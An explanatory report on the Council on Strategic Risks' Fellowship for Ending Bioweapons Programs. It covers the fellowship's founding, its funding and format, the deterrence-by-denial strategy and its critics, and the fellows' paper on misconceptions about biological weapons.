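# The Council on Strategic Risks' Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons Programs

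## Why the Council set up a fellowship on bioweapons programs

The Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons Programs is a research and training program for early- and mid-career professionals who want to work on preventing biological weapons. The Council on Strategic Risks (the Council), a nonprofit security policy institute in Washington, launched the program in 2020 and runs it. The Hertz Foundation's *Biosecurity Resources and Opportunities*, a list that grew out of a September 2025 forum, describes the fellowship as fully funded and up to a year long. The fellowship is non-resident, so fellows do their research from where they live.

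Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official and a senior fellow at the Council, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2021 that the Council had launched the fellowship "last year" and that five people had taken part (*Andy Weber on rendering bioweapons obsolete*, Wiblin and Harris, 2021). Funding records are consistent with a 2020 launch. Open Philanthropy, a grant maker, dates its first support for the Council to March 2020, and Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists recruiting fellows among the purposes of an early grant.

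### Bioweapons programs and the treaty against them

A bioweapons program is a state's organized effort to develop, make or stockpile disease agents or toxins as weapons. Outsiders find it hard to tell which states have one. The researcher W. Seth Carus counted 44 countries that have come under suspicion since 1915, according to the introduction to Paxton's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), a collection of essays from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Of these, 23 had or probably had a program at some point, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one.

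The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no system for verifying that they comply. The same laboratories, equipment and skills can serve medicine or weapons, so even an on-site inspector may struggle to tell which purpose they serve. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol on verification, partly because the Bush administration thought this dual use made the treaty impossible to verify.

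A member that suspects another of violating the treaty can ask the United Nations Security Council to investigate, but the treaty does not say what should happen to a violator. Amanda Moodie Muldowney, a specialist in arms control law who wrote one of the essays in Paxton's collection, expects the Security Council to deadlock whenever the accused is one of its five permanent members or a close ally of one. In November 2022, Russia used the procedure to accuse the United States and Ukraine. Its resolution failed, but she thinks the accusation set a bad precedent for using the procedure to make political attacks.

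The Soviet Union showed how much a member of the treaty could hide. President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969, but Weber told Wiblin and Harris that the Soviet government raised its spending just as the treaty came into force, because it saw a chance to gain an advantage. In the same conversation, he estimated that the Soviet program at one point had about 50 or 60 facilities and 40,000 or 50,000 scientists and engineers. Western governments began to grasp its scope only in 1989, when a defector reached Britain, and Weber calls the episode the greatest Western intelligence failure of the Cold War. In 2021 he still worried about Russia, where foreign visitors had never got into three military facilities, but he worried more about North Korea.

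The Council took up the problem of how to make states less interested in having bioweapons programs, which is the remaining option if nobody can reliably detect or punish such programs.

### The Council and Andy Weber

The Council says it works on systemic risks to security in the 21st century and how they worsen one another. Its work on weapons is done by the Janne E. Nolan Center on Strategic Weapons, led by Christine Parthemore, the Council's chief executive. She was previously senior adviser to the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Nuclear, Chemical and Biological Defense Programs. Weber held the assistant secretary post from 2009 to 2014.

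Weber had worked in the field before he took that post. The Hertz Foundation's *Hon. Andy Weber* calls him a driving force behind parts of Cooperative Threat Reduction (also known as Nunn-Lugar), the American program that secured and dismantled weapons in the former Soviet Union. As a diplomat in Kazakhstan in the early 1990s, he followed up a tip from his car mechanic and helped remove about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. He also worked on what remained of the Soviet biological weapons program. He recalled that the engineers who had built a vast anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan dismantled it themselves under contract to the US Department of Defense. At a Siberian laboratory that Iran was courting, the Americans offered the scientists paid research on vaccines and treatments, on condition that they stop dealing with Iran.

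Weber thinks Cooperative Threat Reduction worked because it dealt directly with the custodians of the weapons and gave them another way to earn a living. He applies a similar lesson about people to recruitment in his own government. As Assistant Secretary he oversaw billions of dollars a year, yet he told Wiblin and Harris that one of the most useful things he did was to start Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity (ELBI), a small fellowship that cost about $100,000 a year. He said its alumni now run much of the federal government's biosecurity work, though he was judging his own project and offered no figures. His view of ELBI helps explain why the Council, where he was a senior fellow by August 2019, would fund fellows.

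Paxton and his co-author Jaime Yassif write in the introduction to the 2024 collection that scholars and officials have built a broad and deep literature on deterring nuclear weapons, but that rigorous work on making bioweapons unattractive to states remains scarce. Such work was probably scarce in 2020 too, which would have given the Council another reason to set up a program that paid people to do it.

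### Making the weapons useless

The Council called its own answer to the problem Making Bioweapons Obsolete. Its strategy is deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to achieve its aim. This can work even if the attacker is never identified. Deterrence by punishment, the more familiar kind, threatens to hurt the attacker afterwards, and that threat is weak when the victim may never learn who the attacker was, or even that there was one.

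Parthemore and Weber (2021) gave the fullest statement of this reasoning a year after the fellowship began, in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*. In outline, they argue that constant genetic sequencing of samples from patients, wastewater and other sources picks up an unusual agent early. Laboratories can use the sequence to design tests within days or weeks, and vaccines soon after, which can be made with existing production methods that need only new instructions. If governments can then protect people fast enough, the attack does not cause the mass harm its planners wanted. A government that foresees this has less reason to use such a weapon, and so less reason to pay for a program.

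Parthemore and Weber drew their evidence from COVID-19. South Korea developed a test in two weeks. One vaccine candidate entered clinical trials in just over a month, and discovery, testing and approval together took about 11 months, when ten years or more had been normal. They admitted that the American response was not good, but argued that the tools had worked and that politics had got in the way of using them. They also conceded that denial would be credible only when Americans and their leaders united against biological threats. They wanted funding for the idea, and complained that the Biden administration's first defense budget cut the Pentagon's main program of biological cooperation with foreign partners by nearly 45 percent.

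Specialists had discussed an earlier version of these ideas in 2019, at a one-day workshop held by the Council and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory. Sandia's *Can the US make bioweapons obsolete?* places the workshop at the laboratory's California site. It almost certainly took place on 27 August, the date given on the cover and in the introduction and agenda of *A Summary of Workshop Discussions* (Singh, Parthemore and Weber, 2020). A background paragraph in that summary gives 29 August, and the abstract in Singh's catalogue entry for *Making Bioweapons Obsolete* copies that date, but the agenda is the best evidence.

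The guests included Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of gene editing, Robert Kadlec, then the senior federal official for health emergencies, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Open Philanthropy, who later handled a grant to the Council. Weber wanted a goal on the scale of the moon landing, as he told Sandia Lab News, in *Can the U.S. make bioweapons obsolete?* (2020). The participants' suggestions were more earthbound:

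- wider sharing of data on disease, with better security for it;
- capacity to test and produce medicines at scale that would outlast the first round of funding, since several earlier facilities had closed or passed into foreign hands;
- new efforts on the model of Cooperative Threat Reduction, to spread norms against these weapons and make whistleblowing likelier;
- plain public communication about risks, to head off misinformation.

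The organizers then added their own recommendations. They wanted the next workshop to cover only man-made threats, because discussion of natural outbreaks, which are a constant concern, tends to crowd out other threats. But the two hosts' next event, in August 2020, was about COVID-19, and the Council on Strategic Risks and Sandia National Laboratories' *Critical steps in preventing future pandemics* treats natural and deliberate threats together. The organizers also wanted to broaden the community beyond traditional biodefense, with far more people from universities and industry. This wish for new people is the workshop's closest link to the fellowship, but the organizers did not recommend a fellowship, and it would be an overstatement to say the workshop produced one.

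### Would better defenses change a secretive state's mind?

Singh and colleagues record that workshop participants disagreed about deterrence. Some thought a plausible defense might be enough to deter an attack. Others replied that an attacker may not reason in a fully logical way, or may use bioweapons in desperation whether or not they work. Participants also disagreed about the need for attribution, which means proving who carried out an attack. Some thought a fast response would deter attackers even without attribution, while others held that states in particular must fear being found out.

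The Soviet case does not settle whether strong biodefense deters bioweapons programs, because the answer depends on why Soviet leaders pursued theirs. Weber holds that they saw military use in the weapons and wanted an edge over the United States, which had given up its own. If so, strong American defenses might have made the weapons less useful to them. But Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, mentioned another possibility, that Moscow assumed the Americans were secretly continuing their program. A government that believes this will see a large American biodefense effort as a cover story and may expand its own weapons program in response.

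Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefense at George Mason University, bases much of her case against denial on that danger. Writing in Paxton's collection, she criticizes Parthemore and Weber's article, among others, and argues that the policy could spread the weapons it is meant to discourage. A credible defense needs quick detection, hospitals that can keep working through a long emergency, an agile drug industry, government agencies that work together, and a cooperative public. The pandemic showed that the United States lacked these. Missile defense depends on one department, but biodefense can fail because of any state government or any person who refuses a vaccine. She says that announcing the country is ready when it is not invites an enemy to attack. And if the Pentagon runs the effort through partner laboratories abroad, rivals will misread it or pretend to, as Russia has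 done for years with laboratories that Cooperative Threat Reduction supports.

She prefers what she calls dissuasion. Most past programs failed or produced little for the resources they used, because the work demands expertise that takes years to build and because secrecy keeps a program's staff from learning from one another. She argues that governments should publicize this widely and stop saying that bioweapons are easy to make. She would also revive talks on verifying compliance with the BWC, since even imperfect inspections force a cheating state to halt or move its work.

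Parthemore and Weber had already answered part of this by admitting that denial depends on politics and urging the government to start on the technical side anyway. Their article does not discuss the risk of misreading, but it does give an example of defense used as a signal. Between 2011 and 2015, the United States and South Korea held joint exercises called Able Response, partly to make North Korea doubt that a biological attack would be worthwhile. The article gives no evidence that the exercises had this effect, and in 2021 Weber still described North Korea's program as advanced.

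His better reply is that the investment is worthwhile even if it deters nobody, because the system that would limit the harm from an attack would also detect natural epidemics. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees that countries should improve their preparedness, and she wants many of the same laboratories and vaccines. But she would put a civilian health agency in charge and drop the language of deterrence.

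The idea has since gained support in government. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) reports that Kadlec, by then an Assistant Secretary of War, presented an official framework for deterring biological weapons at an event centered on a "denial defense". But the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* argues that responding only after an attack penalizes the attacker too little, and that defenses alone cannot keep up as more states, groups and individuals gain the means to attack.

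Weber had come to share the worry about numbers while the fellowship was running. In September 2023 he took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, and one reader asked about artificial intelligence. He said AI would give more people access to "recipes", as the internet had, and so help terrorists who had the intent but lacked the skill. Sophisticated actors would use it to engineer worse pathogens. He said he would not be at all surprised if a biological catastrophe in the next 15 years turned out to be AI-enabled. His remedy had not changed. He called himself a strong believer in deterrence by denial and asked for a "visible, greatly expanded biodefense effort", noting that the Pentagon spent less than a fifth of one percent of its budget on chemical and biological defense.

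## Selecting, funding and training the fellows

The Council recruits fellows through a call for applications, and Weber described the fellowship as a yearly program. In the podcast interview that Wiblin and Harris published in March 2021, he told Robert Wiblin that the Council would probably advertise the next year's places that March. He recommended the program to the podcast's listeners. Wiblin guessed that perhaps hundreds of them might want to follow Weber into work on nuclear and biological risks.

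The Hertz Foundation says the fellowship is for early- to mid-career professionals. Its one-sentence entry lists no required degree, citizenship or years of experience, and no stipend, deadline or selection criteria. The entry describes the fellowship as "fully funded", which presumably means that fellows receive some money, but it doesn't specify whether the money replaces a salary. A stipend far below normal pay would suit people who can do the research alongside a job, but would rule out many who would have to leave one.

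### From research topic to publication

Fellows do independent, policy-relevant research. The subject is broader than the program's name suggests, since the Hertz Foundation includes work on reducing biosecurity risks in general. That could cover laboratory accidents as well as state weapons programs.

The fellowship includes mentoring. Open Philanthropy describes the work it funded at the Council as "policy research and mentorship activities", and the same grant paid for workshops. It is less clear how often fellows meet or whether they take a set course. The nearest guide is a sister program, the Fellowship for Reducing Nuclear Weapons Risks, which the Council set up in 2022. According to fundsforNGOs, a website that reposts funding notices, the Council wanted six early-career fellows to spend six months working with experts from its staff and wider network, learning practical ways to reduce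 nuclear risks and coming up with new ones. The bioweapons fellowship probably used a similar mix of expert contact and independent work, but the nuclear program was newer and shorter, and the Council may have changed its methods by then.

The Council also publishes fellows' work. In December 2020, during the program's first year, it issued a paper co-written by several of them as part of its series of short briefers. Weber was still recommending the paper in September 2023, in the question session that Lizka hosted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

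### Who runs the program

The fellowship almost certainly belongs to the Nolan Center, which does the Council's work on weapons, although Weber and the Hertz Foundation attribute it only to the Council. The center released the Council's handbook on ending catastrophic biological risks, according to the Pandora Report (2022), a biodefense newsletter. The Council's other institutes run fellowships in their own subjects: the Center for Climate and Security on climate, and the Converging Risks Lab on artificial intelligence and national security.

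Parthemore led both the Nolan Center and the Council when the fellowship began. She became the Council's chief executive in January 2020 while still directing the center, according to the Center for Climate and Security's *Christine Parthemore Chosen as New CEO of the Council on Strategic Risks* (2020). She had taught as well as worked in government, and the Milken Institute's *Christine Parthemore* lists her as an adjunct professor at Johns Hopkins University from 2010. The Council's chief executive is now Mallory Stewart, a senior State Department arms control official until 2025, according to *Mallory Stewart*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR).

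The Nolan Center's deputy directors may have handled the fellowship day to day. One was Yong-Bee Lim, who had held research posts in several US government offices and later worked at the Federation of American Scientists. Another is John Moulton, a former Navy diver and bomb-disposal officer, but his entry in the National Academies' *Speaker and Moderator Biographies* does not mention the fellowship.

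Weber helped found the program and publicized it. He very likely mentored fellows too. Wiblin had heard from people in the field that Weber was a great mentor, and Weber told him he wanted to keep mentoring in retirement. Weber may also have taught sessions or helped choose the fellows, but he mentioned neither when he described the program.

### Working from home

A non-resident fellowship is open to people who cannot move to Washington, including those with families, laboratory posts or jobs abroad. It also saves a small institute the cost of office space for its fellows. In 2020, the pandemic would also have made a resident program hard to run.

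Other programs place their fellows inside the institutions that make policy. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) places scientists and engineers in the federal government for a year. The Horizon Fellowship sends people to agencies, congressional offices or think tanks in Washington for up to two years. Fellows in these programs see how officials reach decisions, which is hard to learn from outside.

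Weber's own career advice counts against the non-resident design. He tells newcomers not to eat lunch at their desks, because success in government depends on knowing colleagues as people. He also said that junior staff learn every day from the senior members of their team, with or without a formal mentor. A fellow at home misses most of this and has to rely on arranged calls and occasional events. The format therefore suits someone who wants to write policy analysis better than someone who wants to learn how an agency works. Weber seems to have thought both formats were useful, since in the same interview he recommended the AAAS program to scientists who want to leave lab work.

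### Paying for research or building a network

The organizers of ELBI, Weber's earlier project, instead bring a large class together for a series of events and leave its members in their jobs or degree courses. They founded the program in 2012 with the "vision and support" of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, according to the UPMC Center for Health Security (2016), as the Johns Hopkins center was then called. Weber oversaw that agency at the time, which fits his account of having started the program. By 2018 the money came from Open Philanthropy, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Class of 2018* (2022) acknowledges. Open Philanthropy has also supported the Council's fellowship.

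ELBI publishes its entry rules in detail. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Apply to the ELBI Fellowship* asks for a master's degree or doctorate, current doctoral study, or at least three years of relevant work. For the 2027 class, applicants had until 30 September 2026 to send:

- a personal statement of up to 500 words;
- an essay of up to 1,000 words on a current problem in biosecurity;
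- a résumé and two letters of recommendation;
- a video of no more than two minutes.

The reviewers judge the writing, the applicant's record and the letters, and try to vary the class by geography, technical field and experience. They let applicants use AI to correct grammar but reject anyone who has it write most of the essay or statement.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security chose 31 fellows from more than 300 applicants for 2025 and planned three multi-day workshops for them, according to its announcement, *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025).

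The main argument for ELBI's approach is that it reaches many people cheaply. The 2016 class had 28 members, so if the budget was still about the $100,000 a year that Weber remembered, the program spent roughly $3,600 on each of them. Weber values the program for the contacts it creates. By 2026 it had more than 330 alumni, many of whom could help one another across government departments.

But a series of workshops does not pay anyone to spend months on a neglected question. Paxton and Yassif complain that there is little rigorous work on making bioweapons unattractive to states, which is an argument for funding research directly. A research fellow also finishes with published work to show an employer. The money supports only a few people, though, and much of its value depends on whether officials read what they write.

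People can benefit from both kinds of program. The ELBI classes of 2024 and 2026 each included someone from the Council, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* and *Center announces fellows accepted to 2026 ELBI class*.

### A shorter course for people in mid-career

The Council has since added the Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp for people with more experience. The 2026 version began with an online course on past and present problems in biosecurity, equivalent to a condensed college semester. Participants then met experts and policymakers in the United States for two and a half days, with their travel paid. These details come from *Fellowship, Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp (2026)*, a notice labeled as AI-generated on an effective altruism website. The Hertz Foundation describes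 the same format but gives the length of the meeting as two days.

| | Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons Programs | ELBI | Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Early to mid-career | Graduate degree, doctoral study or three years' work | Ten years or more |
| Length | Up to a year | Ten months, part-time | Online course, then about two days in person |
| Main activity | Independent policy research | Workshops and networking | Taught course and meetings with experts |

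Weber favors starting early because he wants a younger generation to take up these problems. Someone who enters the field at 27 may work in it for decades, and a year of research can help them choose a career. But fellows may wait many years to have any say over policy, and some will leave for other work.

Someone with ten years in defense or public health may already advise ministers or run a budget, so what they learn can affect decisions sooner. The Bootcamp is short because such people can seldom give up a year. It gives priority to citizens of NATO countries and NATO's four Indo-Pacific partners (Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea), partly because participants meet government officials. ELBI excludes only people from countries under American embargoes or sanctions. The Bootcamp's rule makes sense for a course on allied defense, but it gives lower priority to people from most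 of Africa, Asia and Latin America, whose governments also belong to the BWC.

The Council's newer fellowship on artificial intelligence is also for mid-career professionals. It relies on "experiential learning methods", according to MyCVCreator's *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship*, a reposted call for applications. The bioweapons fellowship accepts both early-career and mid-career fellows, but it is probably more practical for those early in their careers because it demands sustained research.

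### The grants and what a fellow might cost

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, first supported the Council in March 2020 and later granted it $2,050,000 over two years. The Council was to use the money to expand its fellowship program, hold workshops and conduct research on biological weapons, and develop a new policy program. Open Philanthropy updated the amount in January 2023 but does not give the original figure.

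The two-year grant averages $1,025,000 a year, so each of the five fellows in the first class could have cost roughly $205,000 a year.

The cost per fellow was certainly lower, because the grant also had to pay for the research, the workshops and the policy program. The five fellows were also from the class before the expansion, and a larger class would lower the figure further. If, for illustration, the Council spent a third of the grant on fellows and doubled the class to ten, the cost would be about $34,000 per fellow per year, a sixth of the first figure. Neither figure is a stipend, since fellowship budgets also cover staff time and events.

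Good Ventures refers to support from Open Philanthropy in May 2023 and records a later grant of $141,222 to the Council for "a biosecurity fellowship", which it does not name. The word "biosecurity" makes the Council's nuclear and climate fellowships unlikely. The bioweapons fellowship is the more natural reading, but the wording could also mean the Bootcamp, which the 2026 notice calls a fellowship too. If the grant paid for five research fellows, it came to about $28,000 each.

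All these grants came from Open Philanthropy. Relying on one donor was a convenient way to start a small program, but the fellowship could lose this funding if Open Philanthropy changes its priorities.

### Whether the fellowship still takes applicants

The fellowship appeared to be open in September 2025. The Hertz Foundation's *Topical Forum Biosecurity* described it in the present tense in a list of opportunities for a forum that month, where Weber was among the speakers. But the organizers crowdsourced the list, and the entry gave no deadline, so it does not prove that the Council was accepting applications at the time.

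It is less clear whether the Council recruited bioweapons fellows in 2026. It took applications for the Bootcamp until 24 April. In August its climate center opened a call for the 2026–2027 Sullivan fellowship, with a deadline of 14 September, according to the Environmental Peacebuilding Association's *Call for Applications* (2026). No similar call for the bioweapons fellowship has come to light for that year. The Council may have paused the program, or it may recruit only when it has money for a new class.

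## What the fellows published and did afterwards

Weber called the five members of the 2020 class "extraordinary people" in the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, but he did not give their names or professions. No list of fellows has turned up for that class or any later one, though the Council may have announced the fellows on its website. Later classes probably existed, since Weber expected to recruit again in 2021 and Open Philanthropy then paid the Council to expand the fellowship.

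The program's fellows are hard to identify from biographies, because the Council uses "fellow" for several kinds of post. It calls its Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp a fellowship, and the Nolan Center also has visiting fellows. One of them, Eva Siegmann, worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity team before she joined the Council, according to her European Leadership Network biography, *Eva Siegmann*. Her experience would suit the Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons Programs, but the biography doesn't mention it.

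It is equally unclear whether other people with ties to the Council were fellows. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security listed Christopher East under the Council's name in the ELBI class of 2024 without giving his role. The Federation of American Scientists' biography of Yong-Bee Lim, the Nolan Center's former deputy director, mentions ELBI in 2018 and an editorial fellowship at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2021. It doesn't mention the bioweapons fellowship, but the biography is short and the fellowship may have been left out.

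### A paper on common misconceptions

The only publication that can be traced to the program's fellows is *Common Misconceptions About Biological Weapons*, a briefer from December 2020. In the session that Lizka hosted, a reader asked Weber which misconceptions in the academic literature he could correct from his time in government. Weber linked to the briefer, called it "outstanding" and credited it to former fellows, without naming them. Given its date, they almost certainly belonged to the class of five and wrote it during their fellowship.

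The outline below rests on a summary in the same discussion, which Claude-1, an early chatbot from Anthropic, wrote. The summary gives the paper's conclusions but not the historical cases or references behind them, and chatbots of that generation made mistakes. The misconceptions and the fellows' replies were roughly these:

- **Bioweapons make no strategic sense.** Countries have used them for strategic ends such as deterrence and intimidation.
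- **They have no tactical use.** They could give one side an advantage in a conflict.
- **They are too risky to pursue.** Governments have accepted large risks when they expected larger benefits. The danger of an accident, or of harm to the attacker's own side, would not necessarily stop them.
- **National leaders make all the decisions.** Officials and institutions have interests of their own, and some leaders may not know what is going on.
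- **Treaties and norms are enough.** Without verification, they cannot reliably deter secret work or reveal it.

The fellows thought these beliefs led people to underestimate the threat. They argued that COVID-19 had exposed serious weaknesses despite decades of effort, and they called for more investment in defense. The summary gives no amount. About two months later, Weber told Wiblin that the United States could solve the problem in about a decade if its defense and health departments spent roughly $20 billion a year on it. The whole defense budget was then about $750 billion.

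### Do states have strategic reasons to want bioweapons?

The fellows' claim about strategy matters most to the Council, because if bioweapons programs had no strategic purpose, better defenses would not give anyone a reason to cancel them.

The best recent test of the claim is an October 2025 article by Glenn Cross, an analyst who has studied Rhodesia's program, and W. Seth Carus, whose count of suspected programs Paxton's collection used. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* argues that advances in biotechnology do not by themselves lead states to start programs. A 2026 annotated bibliography from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory presents the article as an answer to alarmist views of the threat from states.

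By their count, the number of active programs peaked at ten in the late 1970s. In April 2025 the US government reported that Russia and North Korea had offensive programs, that Iran still intended to research biological agents for offensive purposes, and that some Chinese activities raised concerns about compliance. Even if all four had programs, the total would be low by historical standards. Weber also said in 2023 that only a handful of countries were pursuing biological weapons, but he called those few very dangerous.

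Cross and Carus think states have mostly stayed away from bioweapons because the weapons have little military value. Most programs employed fewer than 100 people and never produced an effective weapon. Only Japan has used bioweapons on a large scale, against China during the Second World War. Other attacks were small and achieved little or nothing.

This evidence does not refute the fellows, because a government can want a weapon that later proves disappointing. The Allies organized bioweapons programs during the Second World War so they could retaliate if Germany used such weapons. They overestimated what Germany had, but retaliation was still a strategic purpose.

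The two works conflict more directly over deterrence. The fellows counted it among the purposes bioweapons had served, but Cross and Carus argue that these weapons cannot work as a strategic deterrent. A government has to reveal a weapon for it to deter anyone, and a BWC member that did so would be admitting a violation. Only the United States and Egypt ever disclosed a biological capability while they had one. The United States, Britain and France gave up their bioweapons and relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. Cross and Carus have the stronger argument, at least for the years since the treaty came into force. The fellows' claim is easier to defend for earlier decades.

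The argument from lack of use is weaker. A government that keeps a weapon for deterrence or retaliation hopes never to use it, and few people would call nuclear weapons useless because nobody has used one in an attack since 1945. The record of use is also probably incomplete. Cross and Carus themselves note that covert killings with biological weapons may have gone undetected.

### Assassination, sabotage and the battlefield

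The two works agree more about covert attacks. Intelligence and security services have run most programs since the Second World War, and these programs focused on assassination. Rhodesia and South Africa used biological agents against guerrillas, usually undetected. Cross and Carus take Russia's recent poisonings as a sign that some leaders still value attacks they can plausibly deny. They also think a state might use bioweapons to damage an enemy's farming or infrastructure without open war.

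A regime that fears its own dissidents more than a foreign army therefore has a reason to want a small bioweapons program. Even if the regime announces nothing, a suspicious death may frighten its other opponents. This supports the fellows' claim about strategy, though such killings are much smaller in scale than the mass attacks that the Council's defenses are meant to prevent.

If the fellows meant that bioweapons help armies win battles, the historical record does not support them. The Soviet Union probably developed effective munitions, but Cross and Carus doubt that its military had worked out how to use them on a battlefield, because so little evidence of a Soviet doctrine survives.

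The works also differ on risk. The fellows thought that accidents and harm to a country's own side would not necessarily deter governments. Cross and Carus argue that fear of uncontrollable spread has long deterred them, and that COVID-19 probably strengthened that fear. The choice of agent may explain much of this difference. The known biological assassinations all involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person, so a government could avoid contagious diseases and still run a program.

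Weber also warned against focusing only on contagious agents. In the session hosted by Lizka, he said that contagious agents are the ones that threaten human survival, but that some non-contagious agents are more likely to be used. He would call several million deaths a catastrophe even if humanity survived.

### Who starts a program, and who knows about it

The fellows' point about bureaucracies has strong historical support. Cross and Carus write that influential scientific advisers played a decisive part in creating some programs. Their examples include Frederick Banting in Canada, Paul Fildes in Britain, Shiro Ishii in Japan and Wouter Basson in South Africa. Such advisers rarely had more than a vague idea of how an army would use the weapons. In the United States, weak intelligence about Germany helped justify a program that leading scientists already favored.

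Political leaders did not always control bioweapons work. The German SS pursued offensive research even though Hitler had forbidden it. Mussolini came to support Italy's program, but historians do not know whether he was aware of it at the start. Rhodesia's leaders were complicit in their country's program but went to great lengths to distance themselves from it.

These cases complicate the fellows' claim that bioweapons serve strategic goals. Some programs started without a clear military purpose and officials looked for one later, so the reasons they gave may not explain why the work began.

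They also expose a difficulty for deterrence by denial. Better American defenses might persuade a president or a general that a biological attack would fail, but they may have less effect on a laboratory director who wants to protect a budget. A leader who does not know about a program also cannot cancel it. The strategy probably works best when a top leader takes an interest. In Weber's view, the American program would not have ended without President Nixon's personal demand.

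### Norms and hidden programs

Neither the fellows nor Cross and Carus think norms alone can keep states from developing bioweapons. Cross and Carus observe that the norms are increasingly challenged, yet the number of programs has not visibly risen. They conclude that the weapons' limited usefulness restrains states more than norms do, and that governments readily sign treaties against weapons they don't much want. They still consider the norm a real influence, because nearly every government with a bioweapons program has tried to hide the program.

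They also agree with the fellows that such programs are hard to discover. Besides the Soviet case, they cite the Second World War, when the Allies overestimated Germany's program and knew little about the extent of Japan's.

This makes it hard to trust Cross and Carus's claim that the number of states pursuing bioweapons is at an all-time low. Their figure can include only the programs that outsiders have detected or suspected. If most programs are now small and belong to security services, several could be missing from the count. The claim is more convincing for large military programs, which need dedicated units, training and special weapons that other countries are more likely to notice.

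### New technology and the case for more spending

The fellows' argument, as summarized, does not depend on new technology, so it is compatible with the central claim in Cross and Carus, who point out that biology has advanced enormously without a matching rise in state programs. A military program still needs money, facilities, organization, experienced people and a government that wants it.

The disagreement over policy is sharper. The fellows wanted more investment in defense, and the Council wants that investment to address natural outbreaks as well as attacks. Cross and Carus object to the wider practice of treating natural disease, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks as a single catastrophic risk. They think this exaggerates the danger and can draw money away from other needs. They want governments to focus on more likely uses of bioweapons, such as assassination, sabotage and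 economic attacks.

A fast national vaccine system would do little to protect a single dissident from poison. If Cross and Carus are right about how bioweapons are most likely to be used, the main reasons to spend money on such a system would be natural epidemics and the small chance of a mass attack. They think only an apocalyptic group would want to release a lethal pathogen on a mass scale, and they report that exhaustive searches have found no such group today. Governments may still want to prepare for a mass attack, but the fellows' claim that states have strategic reasons for bioweapons is not enough to determine how much they should spend.

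### Other publications and later careers

No other publication can be tied to a fellow in this program. The nearest candidate is Siegmann's commentary *Deterrence without destruction*, which the European Leadership Network published in November 2024. She argues that nuclear weapons are a poor deterrent against biological threats, and that governments should use the BWC's mechanisms along with deterrence by denial. Her argument is close to the Council's position, but the commentary cannot be counted as the fellowship's work without evidence that she took part.

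There are few signs that the misconceptions paper had much influence. Weber praised it, but was part of the institute that published it. Cross and Carus discuss many of the same topics without citing it.

There is no documented later job for anyone known to have been a fellow. When Weber praised the careers of ELBI's alumni to Wiblin and Harris, the Council's own program was only a year old. In September 2023 he described the paper as the work of former fellows, but he did not say where they had gone to work.
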